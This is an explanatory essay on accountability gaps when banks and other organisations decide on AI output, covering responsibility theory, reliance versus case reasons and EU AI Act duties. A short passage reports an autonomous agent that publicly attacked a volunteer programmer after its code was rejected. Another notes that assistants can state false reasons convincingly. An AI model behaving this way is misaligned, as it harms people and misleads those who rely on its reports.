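# Accountability for organisational decisions that rest on AI output: reasons, records and legal duties

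## What an accountability gap is

Banks, employers, public bodies and advisory firms now base many decisions on AI *output*, which here means whatever an AI system returns to them, such as a score, flag, ranking, summary or draft. An *accountability gap* exists when a decision has effects but nobody can both give an adequate account of it and bear the consequences. Such gaps are older than AI, since large organisations have always made decisions that no single person could explain afterwards. AI output adds a new way for them to arise, because everyone involved can attribute the decision to it.

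In a hypothetical case, a woman asks her bank for €10,000 over four years to buy a car. A scoring tool that the bank bought from an outside supplier flags her application as "high risk". The credit officer has her payslips, her bank statements and the bank's written lending rule, which caps a customer's monthly repayments on all debts at 40% of net income. He refuses the loan. She writes to ask why, and he answers that the system flagged her as high risk. She asks why that made refusal the right decision, and he has nothing to add.

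The refusal may have been correct. Perhaps she could not afford the loan. The trouble is that nobody at the bank can show it.

### An actor, a forum and possible consequences

Much of the research on algorithmic systems borrows its definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what he or she did, and the forum may ask questions and then judge. The actor may then face consequences, such as a fine, a dismissal, a reversed decision or just bad publicity.

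Bovens argues that an accountability relation requires the possibility of consequences, though some scholars think reporting and debate are enough. Without that possibility, he says, the actor is only volunteering information. For a similar reason, he does not count transparency as accountability. A bank could publish the code of its scoring tool without any particular person having to read it, ask questions about it or reach a verdict.

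Bovens wrote about public bodies in the European Union. *Computer Says No* (2021) and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) both apply his definition to algorithmic systems, and *Computer Says No* stresses that people owe accounts inside the organisation as well as to outsiders. In the loan case, the actor is the officer, or the bank as a legal body, and cannot be the tool. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can sue an AI system or send it to prison. "The system flagged you" therefore treats as the actor something that cannot do what an actor has to do.

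The bank answers to several forums for this refusal. The applicant wants to know whether the bank had her facts right and what she could change. The officer's manager and the board want to know whether he followed the bank's lending policy. An auditor looks for evidence in the file that he did, a regulator asks whether the bank treats its customers as the rules require, and a court decides whether the refusal was lawful. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Each forum wants different information and applies its own criteria, so an account that satisfies one may not satisfy another. *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to translate the reasoning behind a system's statistical output separately for the staff who use it, compliance teams, senior management, the person affected and outside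 auditors.

The applicant is the weakest of these forums. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) counts both users and people harmed by a system as forums, partly because customers have rights to information about decisions that concern them. A right to information meets only part of Bovens's test for a forum. The applicant can question the bank and disbelieve its answer, but she will usually need the regulator or a court to impose consequences.

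### Three questions inside one "why?"

When the applicant asks "why?", the question may be about the model, the officer or the merits of the refusal. People call an answer to any of these an "explanation".

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) gives a credit-scoring example using SHAP, a method that splits a model's output into a contribution from each input. The applicant has a low income, a stable job and two recent defaults. The calculation starts from a base value of 0.4, adds 0.3 for the defaults and 0.2 for the income, and subtracts 0.1 for the job. The estimated default probability is therefore 0.8, which is above the lender's threshold, so the lender refuses. The breakdown is a *faithful explanation* if those contributions actually produced the 0.8, but not if they merely sound plausible.

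Someone who wants to know what the officer did needs to know how he used the tool's output, and no analysis of the model contains that information. Tajouri and colleagues distinguish a recommendation, which only suggests that someone should act, from a decision, which changes how things stand. The tool's flag was a recommendation, and the officer made the decision. He may have read the statements first and used the flag as a check, or he may have seen the flag and stopped reading. Or the bank's procedure may turn every flag into a refusal unless an officer objects.

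Another question is why the refusal was right. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) holds that an answer consists of the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, connected by an argument that both the customer and a supervisor can follow.

Suppose the bank fully answers the questions about the model and the officer. Its letter accurately lists every contribution to the score and says that the officer saw the flag at 10.14 and refused the loan at 10.16 without opening the applicant's bank statements. The applicant now knows what happened, but she still has no reason to think that someone with her income and debts should be refused. The contribution of 0.3 for recent defaults describes how the model behaves, but the bank has not explained why it should lend or refuse on that basis. If the letter listed "postcode" instead of "recent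 defaults", it would be just as complete, but the refusal would be much harder to defend.

A decision can also have a good justification when nobody knows how the decision-maker's mind, or model, reached it. Górski compares a bank that uses a credit score to a judge. Nobody expects a judgment to describe how the judge's neurons fired. A judge who lacks specialist knowledge calls an expert, and in practice courts rarely depart from the expert's conclusions, but the judge still cannot simply write that an expert has decided the matter. Górski thinks the bank should meet the same expectation.

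This distinction has been in the AI literature since at least 2017, when *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* described a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) add that people affected by decisions ask for both kinds of account, and that describing how an outcome came about does not directly answer doubts about its legitimacy. Both papers mostly work with two categories, explanation and justification. What the officer did with the flag is easily lost because it does not fit neatly into either.

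### Reasons and records

In the loan file, the applicant's net income is €2,000 a month. She already repays €600 a month on other debts, and the new loan would add €250. Her repayments would total €850, or 42.5% of her income, which is over the bank's 40% limit. These are *case reasons*, meaning facts about the case, and the rule applied to them, that support the decision whether or not anyone used an AI system. A refusal letter that gave this calculation and left out the flag would be an *independent justification*. The applicant could check it and could also challenge it, for instance by showing that one of the old debts ends next month.

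*Reliance reasons* are grounds for trusting a system's output in this kind of case. Suppose the supplier ran the tool over several years of old loans and counted how many of the borrowers it flagged later defaulted. If the proportion was high, the officer has some ground for taking the flag seriously without knowing how the tool works. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give an example of people relying on medicines in this way: doctors have trusted paracetamol for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain.

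Some authors use "justification" only for something close to reliance reasons. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) applies the term to the use of a model as a whole, for everyone it might assess, and places the burden of showing that the model is reliable on developers and deciding authorities, because ordinary applicants lack the expertise to test it. Evidence of reliability can support a bank's policy of using the tool, but it would be the same in every flagged person's file and contains nothing about this applicant's €850. Scholars disagree about whether reliance reasons can ever be enough on their own. Babic and colleagues would trust a reliable and justifiable model that nobody can explain, whereas Górski wants the facts and the rules of the individual case.

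Records divide in a similar way. The bank's *system log* automatically records each event and its time: application received, output "high risk", status changed to "refused". Even a flawless log does not contain the officer's reasons. A *reasoning trail* is a record that someone makes at the time of the decision. It covers the evidence, the reasons, the output seen and what the output changed. For this loan, it might be four lines: the payslips and statements, the sum that gives 42.5%, the flag, and a note that the officer did the sum before he looked at the flag and that the flag changed nothing.

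*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's output too readily, including when other evidence contradicts it. If the sum had come to 30%, well inside the bank's rule, and the officer had still refused because of the flag, one might naturally suspect automation bias, but there would be other possible explanations. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), which also uses the example of a bank employee deciding on an AI credit assessment, notes that a person may lack the time, context or skill to do more than rubber-stamp, and that some people deliberately follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility.

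### Where the account breaks

The simplest break occurs when nobody ever had case reasons. The officer saw the flag and refused the application without reading the payslips. If the applicant complains, a colleague can open the file, do the sum and find that the rule supports the refusal. That might justify upholding it, but it doesn't explain why the officer refused her, because he would have done so even if the sum had come out at 30%. Public inquiries have found real decisions of this type, with far more at stake than a car.

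In another version, the officer does the sum properly on a notepad, throws the page away, and leaves the bank before the complaint arrives. The system log shows a flag followed by a refusal, as it would if he had never done the sum. Accountability in Bovens's sense is retrospective, so it depends on what evidence survives until someone asks about the decision. Nguyen and colleagues describe a wider form of this loss, in which staff handovers, system updates and model drift gradually weaken the means of holding people to account.

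Sometimes the person with the reasons lacks the authority. Suppose the officer reads the file, finds that the applicant can afford the loan and wants to approve it. Only head office can override a flag, and it sees only the flag. The officer is then a *reviewer*, someone who checks an output before it takes effect. Head office is the *decision-maker*, the person or body with authority to take the decision and the duty to answer for it, but it has no case reasons. The problem is worse if the bank's letter carries the officer's name, because he then answers on paper for a decision he has no power to change. Nguyen and colleagues call this nominal responsibility. Their evidence for it is thin, with three coded passages from the literature and three from their 27 interviews with AI professionals. That is the fewest of any of their 20 themes, though they warn that such counts do not measure how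 common a condition is. One option Bovens gives forums is to hold the organisation itself to account and leave it to work out who did what.

The remaining break is at the supplier. The bank asks which data the tool uses and how often its flags are wrong, and the supplier replies that this is a trade secret. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, calls the supplier the *provider*, the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. The bank is the *deployer*, which uses the system under its own authority. The Act uses *high-risk system* for a class of system with the strictest duties. This class includes credit scoring, so a high-risk system can flag an applicant as low risk. Nguyen and colleagues found sources in both the literature and their interviews that attribute opacity to commercial secrecy, and they regard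 it as something companies actively maintain. The ICO holds the buyer primarily responsible for making sure that a system can produce an explanation for the person affected.

The supplier withholds information about the model and its error rates, but it cannot withhold the applicant's payslips or the bank's own lending rule. If the bank has reasons drawn from the applicant's case, it can justify the refusal whatever the supplier does. Otherwise, its justification depends entirely on a document that belongs to another company.

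Nguyen and colleagues argue that not all such breaks can be repaired. On their view, some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible regardless of effort, because no party remains who could explain, submit to judgement and face consequences. Their example is OpenClaw, open-source software for AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. One such agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer after its code was rejected, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person operating it. The break in the loan case is easier to repair because the bank is a legal person with a board, a regulator and a named officer. Even on their view, the impossibility lasts only as long as the arrangement does, and a bank can change who reads files, who may override a flag and which suppliers it buys from.

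### Memos, drafts and advice

A scoring tool returns a flag without an argument, so it is easy to see that the reasons are missing. But general assistants, the chat systems that draft memos, summarise evidence and suggest courses of action, return output that already looks like reasons.

Suppose the officer gives the file to such an assistant and asks for a credit memo. He gets two fluent paragraphs that recommend refusal because of "irregular income". The phrase looks like a case reason, but it is only output unless he has checked it against the payslips. The assistant may have misread a yearly bonus. If it has and he doesn't check, he gives the applicant a specific but false reason that he believes is true. Górski expects language models to be able to write justifications for credit decisions, but he warns that these can seem convincing while the models present false information as fact.

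*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, argues that organisations mostly rely on informal custom to decide who answers for AI-written text in a finished document, so ownership is unclear when something goes wrong. It also argues that polished output gets too little scrutiny, and that checking it takes up the skilled staff time the organisation hoped to save.

Reasons for relying on the output are also harder to find here. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) observes that research on decision aids mainly explains how users come to trust a system and how that trust affects their reliance, but does not explain how to judge whether a specific recommendation is worth relying on. The supplier of a credit tool can count the defaults among old loans. A consultancy that used an assistant to help it advise a client to close a factory has no comparable set of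 past cases, and it will never observe what would have happened if the factory had stayed open.

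## Arguments over whether decision-makers need reasons of their own

The credit officer could have defended his refusal by citing the payslips and the bank's 40% rule, without mentioning the flag. Philosophers disagree about whether he needed reasons of his own. Some hold that a well-tested system gives a decision-maker all the justification he needs, while others hold that someone without his own reasons should not make the decision. The dispute overlaps with an older one about whether anyone is responsible for what a learning machine does.

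### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the common view that people are responsible only for what they can control. An operator who runs a machine according to its manual accepts responsibility for the results, because the manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility passes to the manufacturer. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits neither case, because its manufacturer cannot predict what it will learn and no manual can describe it to the operator. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame anyone for that wait. Society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a *responsibility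 gap*.

He considers two answers to the question of responsibility and rejects both. The first is to have a human expert check every output and take responsibility for it, but he says nobody would then need the machine. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. The second is to point to error rates, but he says that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this does not rule out an error. Reliance reasons would therefore not satisfy him, and he expects case reasons to be missing in the places where people most want the machine.

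His argument is about machines that act without human intervention, but the bank's tool only returns a flag. The officer has the file and could have read it. Even if nobody could have predicted the flag, somebody at the bank decided what would happen after one.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think Matthias described one of at least four responsibility gaps. He described a *culpability* gap, in which nobody deserves blame for a harm because nobody intended it or could have foreseen or prevented it. In a *moral accountability* gap, people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why she made a diagnosis. A *public accountability* gap opens when public bodies cannot explain themselves to citizens, for instance because discretion has moved from officials to programmers and outside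 suppliers. An *active responsibility* gap exists when the people who design, buy or use a system do not know what they ought to prevent, or lack the ability or motivation to prevent it.

An officer who can tell a refused applicant only that the system flagged her is in a moral accountability gap, even if the refusal was correct and there is no harm to blame anyone for. Compensating wrongly refused applicants would not help him explain the refusal. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that explainable models would not close every gap and are not always needed to close one. On their view, a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable system into use can answer for that choice, however opaque the system is.

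Others reply that existing duties already settle who is responsible. Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci class as "deflationists", compare AI systems with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution. Society accepts that nobody is to blame for such a collapse, provided the builders kept the risk to each person as low as the technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are tolerable, but object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for a system whose behaviour emerges from many people's contributions. They add that leaving the standard to engineers would let a profession judge itself, and point out that courts hearing medical negligence cases have been moving away from relying only on doctors' opinions of good practice.

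Scholars also disagree about the concept of a responsibility gap. *Responsibility gaps and technology* attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to any advanced technology. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones.

In the loan case, the deflationists seem to be right about who is responsible. The bank still has duties to its customers, and the officer still has duties to the bank, even though a tool flagged the application. But the officer can be clearly responsible for the refusal and still be unable to say why it was right.

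### Blame for the nearest person

A person can also take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, however, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

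Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, and had kept the reactor running. Within a fortnight, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error.

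Elish finds the same pattern in coverage of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot returned control to the pilots, who stalled the aircraft. American reports focused on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on that plane.

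The pattern does not always hold. When the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiry had traced the fault. She studies public perception, particularly in the United States, and does not claim to show how courts assign liability or how often crumple zones occur.

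Whether the loan officer is in one depends on his working conditions. If he has the file, enough time and the authority to approve, he has control, and it is fair to blame him for not doing the sum. If the bank allows him two minutes a file and counts every override against him, he has very little control. A rule that decision-makers must have their own reasons would then make his position worse, because he would be signing for reasoning he had no time to do. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes a related complaint about the phrase "human in the loop", which implies oversight without specifying what the person can see or change. The paper's argument is about language, and its planned study of the workplaces concerned is still to come.

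### The dilemma of independent justification

Even if the officer has the time and the authority, asking him to justify the refusal without citing the flag creates a dilemma. If the other reasons for refusing are enough, the flag added nothing and the bank wasted its money on the tool. If the flag did add something, a ban on citing it discards evidence.

The dilemma hardly matters under the 40% rule, because the applicant's repayments would come to 42.5% of her income whatever the tool returned. It becomes serious when the rule is about a risk. Suppose the bank has no cap on repayments and instead refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 20%.

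Of 1,000 applicants like her, 100 will default, which is 10%. The tool flags 60% of the defaulters and 15% of the others. That makes 60 defaulters and 135 people who would repay, or 195 flagged applicants in all. The chance that a flagged applicant defaults is therefore

0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.06 / 0.195 ≈ 31%.

If nothing in her file sets her apart from the other 999, the file alone leaves her at 10% and supports approval. The flag takes her over the limit, so an honest justification of this refusal must mention it. An officer who searched the file for something that sounded bad enough, and put that in the letter instead, would be giving a false account of his decision.

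If the bank ignores the flag and lends to all 195 flagged applicants, 60 of them will default. If it refuses them all, it turns away 135 people (69%) who would have repaid.

Her file might also contain a letter from another lender about missed payments. Such letters appear in the files of 30% of defaulters and 10% of others, so among the 1,000 applicants, 30 defaulters and 90 others have one. Based on the letter alone, her chance of default would be 30 in 120, or 25%, and the officer could refuse the loan without relying on the flag.

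The letter counts as a case reason because it contains a claim about her. She can reply that the debt was her brother's, or that she paid it off in March, and the officer can check. A bare flag gives her nothing to deny, so it does not count as a case reason, even though the step from either to a percentage relies on counts of past borrowers. The difference would shrink if the bank told her which data had produced the flag.

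### Counting the same evidence twice

An officer who has both the letter and the flag may want to combine them, which is easy with odds. The odds of default start at 1 to 9. The letter multiplies them by three, and the flag multiplies them by four (60% divided by 15%). The result is 12 to 9, or a 57% chance of default.

Multiplying in this way is valid only if the letter and the flag are independent among defaulters and also among people who repay. They generally won't be if the tool's inputs included the letter. In an extreme case, the tool flags all 30 defaulters and all 90 people who repay who have such a letter. It also flags another 30 defaulters and 45 people who repay on unrelated grounds. The totals are still 60 and 135, so a test of the tool would give the same error rates as before. But an applicant with both a letter and a flag is now one of 120 people, 30 of whom default. Her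 chance of default is 25%, the same as with the letter alone, so the officer who arrived at 57% had counted the letter twice.

For flagged applicants with no letter, the figure is 30 in 75, or 40%. So in this example the flag adds most when the officer can find nothing in the file to explain it, which is a difficulty for the view that he should rely on the file.

The mistake would not change this refusal, because 25% and 57% are both over the limit. It would change the result at a bank that refused above 30%, or that set its interest rate by risk. The officer cannot detect the mistake from the tool's error rates, which are the same in both versions. He needs to know which inputs the tool used and how much each one mattered.

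Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, discusses the philosopher Krishnan's proposal that people can reconcile a system's output with their own judgement once they know which features it considered. The officer needs more than this to avoid double counting. He would learn from a list of inputs that the tool had used the letter, but not that the letter accounted for the whole flag. Buijsman also doubts how well the proposal would work in practice, because in experiments people who saw how much each feature mattered decided little better than people who did not.

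### The case for relying on a reliable system

The best-known defence of reliance reasons is Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Like Babic and colleagues with their paracetamol example, London compares AI to medical treatments that work for unknown reasons, and he sees no case for holding AI to a higher standard. As Buijsman reports the argument, a hospital that prefers an explainable system to a more accurate one will harm patients through missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. London limits the claim to fields where people do not know the underlying causes.

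Durán and Jongsma defend a more general position, *computational reliabilism*, which holds that a belief based on a system's output is justified if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They also require that people have specified, coded, used and maintained the system properly, and that its inputs make sense to experts in the field. Buijsman gives the example of a system that scores faces for criminality. It might do well on a test set but would still not meet these conditions, because expert knowledge does not support the idea that facial structure indicates crime.

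Buijsman uses John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice to explain how a general record of success could justify refusing one person. A trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a particular verdict is justified because the court followed that procedure, even though some verdicts are wrong. On this reasoning, the bank could tell the applicant that it applies a well-tested policy to everyone and has applied it to her. One weakness of the comparison is that a trial includes hearing the defendant's evidence, whereas the applicant had no such hearing from the tool.

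Decision-makers also rely on more familiar sources, such as instruments and experts. A police officer relies on a breath test without knowing how the sensor works, and a bank lends against a surveyor's valuation without repeating the survey. In both cases it would be silly to ask for a justification that left out the instrument or the expert. But the breath test measures the quantity that the law limits, and a technician can check the device against a sample of known strength. The surveyor can be wrong, but the bank can ask her why she valued the house so low, and she can point to the damp.

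The flag is a forecast, which makes its reliability harder to keep checking. The supplier tested the tool on old loans, where it could see who had defaulted. Once the bank refuses everyone the tool flags, it no longer finds out which of them would have repaid, so its evidence about false alarms gets older every year. A bank that wants to keep relying on the flag would have to lend to some flagged applicants to see whether they repay.

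### The case for reasons of one's own

London's argument rests on outcomes, and Buijsman answers it on the same basis. An accurate system does not necessarily lead people to accurate decisions, and in several experiments people with an accurate system decided no better, or even worse, than people without one. He adds that organisations need reasons to correct mistakes. An applicant can accept every fact in the file and still think the bank drew the wrong conclusion, but she cannot challenge reasoning she has never seen. A bank that does not know why it wrongly refused someone will also have trouble preventing similar refusals.

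He concedes that this is not decisive. If an opaque system still leads to better results despite these difficulties, outcomes give no reason to prefer a less accurate system that people can explain. The remaining arguments concern how organisations should treat people. Meyerson and Mackenzie hold that people should have a chance to present their side even when the decision-maker would reach the right result without it. Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, which requires people to know the rules so they can plan around them and the reasons for decisions so they can challenge mistakes. Buijsman accepts that a bank could meet part of this need by publishing its system's purpose, error rates and biases. People could then object to the system as a whole, but an individual applicant would still struggle to challenge her own refusal, and reliance reasons would leave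 her with the same difficulty.

Shabad (2026), a former security chief who has worked in banking, proposes a practical test in his opinion piece *The three-year test*. He asks whether a senior leader could defend an important decision three years later, under hostile questioning and without documents or system logs. His main example is Danske Bank, whose directors could not answer some of the Danish regulator's questions because the bank had not properly documented its decisions. That was a money-laundering scandal, not an AI failure, and it fits the test poorly because the regulator complained of missing documents, which Shabad's leader may not use. Few people could recall an individual loan after three years. The more reasonable part of his demand is that somebody understood the decision when the organisation made it.

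Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, questions whether organisations have to choose between accuracy and explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that when data come in meaningful categories, such as income and past defaults, simple models often predict about as well as opaque ones. She says organisations should in such cases use a model that people can read instead of adding explanations to an opaque one, since those explanations can misdescribe how the model works. Buijsman cites four studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

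London's argument holds only where the opaque system is more accurate, so he and Rudin disagree less than they seem to. A hospital that analyses scans may have to choose between accuracy and a readable model, but a bank with a table of incomes and debts should first check whether it has to. A readable model would also have shown the officer that the letter produced the flag, which would have stopped him counting the letter twice. The bank would still have had to justify refusing people who have such letters.

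### Which decisions each kind of reason fits

Buijsman proposes keeping opaque systems but no longer using them to produce something close to the final decision. He describes a system for suspected sepsis that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty, rather than predicting whether the patient has sepsis. Doctors decide from the test results and can explain the decision without mentioning the system. This answers half of the dilemma, because output that helps someone find the case reasons can be useful without being part of the justification. The bank's tool could likewise prompt the officer to ask for letters from other lenders. But if there are none, he has only a flag and an ordinary file. In the example where the tool flagged everyone with a letter, a flagged applicant without one has a 40% chance of default, and an officer restricted to case reasons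 must approve her.

In another of Buijsman's examples, a health insurer's system automatically pays high-scoring claims. An employee assesses the rest without AI, so every rejected claimant can talk to a person who has reasons for the decision. Reliability is enough to justify the automatic payments, since nobody needs to contest a claim the insurer has paid.

A bank could copy this by automatically approving the 805 unflagged applicants, of whom 40, or 5%, would default, and sending the other 195 to the officer without showing him the flag. But he would soon realise that he receives only flagged files. He would then either ignore this evidence and start from the 10% default rate of all applicants, or start from the 31% rate among those he sees and so rely on the flag without mentioning it in his reasons. This is less of a problem for the insurer, because a claim usually depends on whether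 the policy covers what happened, which an employee can establish from the file.

Independent justification therefore suits decisions that depend on facts a person can check, such as a repayment cap, the terms of an insurance policy or an allegation of misconduct. It is also the only option for advice like that on the factory closure, where nobody has error rates to cite. Reliance reasons are enough for many decisions in a person's favour and for decisions to investigate further. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Buijsman cites, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan separately, and a concern from either led to more tests. If only the AI system flagged a woman's scan, there were no case reasons for recalling her, but the tests would provide some before anyone made a diagnosis.

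It is hard to justify refusing an applicant on a forecast alone. If the bank does so, an honest account must cite the flag, its error rates and the data behind it, and give the applicant a chance to correct the data. The bank must also defend the 20% limit, because a person, not the tool, decided that a 31% chance of default was enough to refuse someone who would probably repay.

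## What the EU AI Act requires to be recorded and explained

The EU AI Act gives the supplier of an AI system and the bank using it duties about logs, instructions, oversight and notice, and it gives the loan applicant a right to an explanation. It does not settle whether a bank may refuse someone on a forecast alone. In an ordinary loan refusal, no article requires anyone to write down the officer's reasons for that particular decision, although the bank may have to state them if the applicant asks.

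The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the articles as amended. For a bank that uses a credit tool, the amendments changed the content of the duties little but postponed most of them to December 2027.

### Which systems count as high-risk

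Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as the bank's credit tool. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which also include recruitment, decisions about dismissal, public benefits, and life and health insurance. The entry on credit covers only natural persons (individuals), so a tool that scored a limited company for a business loan would not be high-risk.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence the decision. To qualify, a system must serve one of four limited functions: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or preparing for an assessment. The supplier of the bank's tool cannot use the exemption, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling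 means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their finances.

Software that only copies figures from payslips into a form might fall outside the logging rules, even though an officer would base his sum on its output and one misread figure could change the result.

The supplier first decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its assessment, register the system and show the assessment to national authorities on request. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, warns that operators could use the exemption to escape the Act's safeguards, since nobody has to explain an exempt system's role to the people it affects. If an authority disagrees with the assessment, it can order the supplier to comply, and a supplier that misclassified its system to get round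 the rules faces a fine.

### Who owes what

These are the main duties relevant to the loan, as set out in the text that Osborne Clarke published. The market surveillance authority is the national body that enforces the Act.

| Article | Who owes it | What they owe | Who receives it | Does it cover the officer's case reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Supplier | A tool that can log events automatically | The bank, as part of the tool | No |
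| 13 | Supplier | Instructions that state the tool's accuracy and limits | The bank | No, mainly reliance reasons |
| 14 | Supplier | A tool that people can oversee and override | The bank's staff | No |
| 18 | Supplier | Technical documents, kept for ten years | National authorities | No |
| 19 | Supplier | Logs under its control, kept for at least six months | Nobody named | No |
| 26(2) and (6) | Bank | Competent oversight, and logs kept for at least six months | Nobody named | No |
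| 26(11) | Bank | Notice that it uses a high-risk system | The applicant | No |
| 27 | Bank | An assessment of effects on fundamental rights | The market surveillance authority | No, only the planned procedure |
| 86 | Bank | An explanation of the decision | The applicant | Possibly, if she asks |

### What the supplier must build and hand over

A log can meet Article 12 and still contain very little about the refusal. It must record events that help people spot risks, let the supplier monitor the tool after selling it, and let the bank monitor it in use. The Act sets no minimum contents for a credit tool's log, so one that records only when an application came in and what the tool returned might comply. If the officer records his decisions in separate lending software, the refusal may not appear in the log at all.

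Article 13 would help the bank whose supplier called its error rates a trade secret, because the instructions must state the tool's accuracy. But the article does not specify which measure of accuracy the supplier must use. In the earlier example, the tool flagged 60 of the 100 defaulters and 135 of the 900 people who would repay. It was right about 825 of the 1,000 applicants, so the supplier could truthfully declare an accuracy of 82.5%. A tool that never flagged anyone would score 90%. The officer cannot work out from either figure that a flagged applicant has a 31% chance of default.

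The bank could object that such a figure is useless, because Article 13 also requires the supplier to make the tool transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output. The bank has a weaker claim to details about the inputs, because the supplier must give specifications for the input data only "when appropriate" and describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable". So if the officer suspects that the tool has already counted a letter about missed payments, the bank has no clear right to find out.

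Sometimes the supplier does not have the information either. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) consider a recruitment system that uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. They argue that if the model's developer withholds technical details, the supplier will struggle to prove that it complies, and the employer will struggle to oversee the system. They draw on legal analysis and work with one partner bank, and have not yet tested the checklist they propose. Article 25(4) requires the developer and the supplier to agree in writing what information the supplier needs, and the amended Act allows fines for breaching that duty.

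Under Article 14, the supplier must deliver the tool in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override a flag and stop the system. The article does not require them to open the payslips before they accept a flag, or to resist the bias. A tool could comply even if nobody ever pressed its override button, but it would breach the article if it turned every flag into a refusal with no way to intervene. Experiments have tested whether this kind of oversight catches wrong output.

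Article 18 requires suppliers to keep documents describing the tool, its quality controls and its official approvals. National authorities can demand these documents for ten years after the tool reaches the market, but the article does not give the applicant access to them. AlgoSoc suggests that she might do better to ask a court, under national law, for the documents, the logs and the instructions.

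### What the bank must do

Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Suppose, as before, that an officer reads the file but only head office can override a flag. The bank cannot rely on the officer for oversight, because he lacks authority. Head office staff have authority but see only the flag, so it is doubtful whether they have the necessary support. The article sets no minimum time per file, so an officer given two minutes per applicant would have to argue that "support" includes time.

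The six-month minimum for logs matters less to a bank than to most deployers, because financial institutions must keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires. An employer that rejects a candidate with the help of a recruitment tool is not covered by that rule and must keep the log for a period that suits the system's purpose, which could be longer than six months. If the employer reasonably chooses six months, the log may be deleted before a candidate complains in the eighth month.

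The bank must also tell the applicant that it uses a high-risk system to make the decision or help make it. Article 26(11) does not specify when. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Austrian ministry responsible for consumer protection, recommends telling people at the time the organisation uses the system and again in the letter announcing the decision. It also recommends mentioning the right to an explanation. That advice follows one of the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves.

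The bank must assess the tool's likely effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Article 27 places this duty on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A private employer with a recruitment tool does not have to make this assessment. The assessment covers who the tool might harm, how people will oversee it and how the bank will handle complaints. Since the amendments, the bank can refer to parts of its data protection assessment instead of repeating them.

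This assessment could state that officers always calculate an applicant's repayments before they look at the flag. That would be good evidence of the bank's policy, but not of whether the officer followed it when he refused this loan.

### Whether anyone must record the case reasons

For the loan, the Act does not require anyone to record a human's reasons, and people sometimes object to this. The duties to log and keep documents concern the system, and the oversight duties concern who oversees it and what they are able to do.

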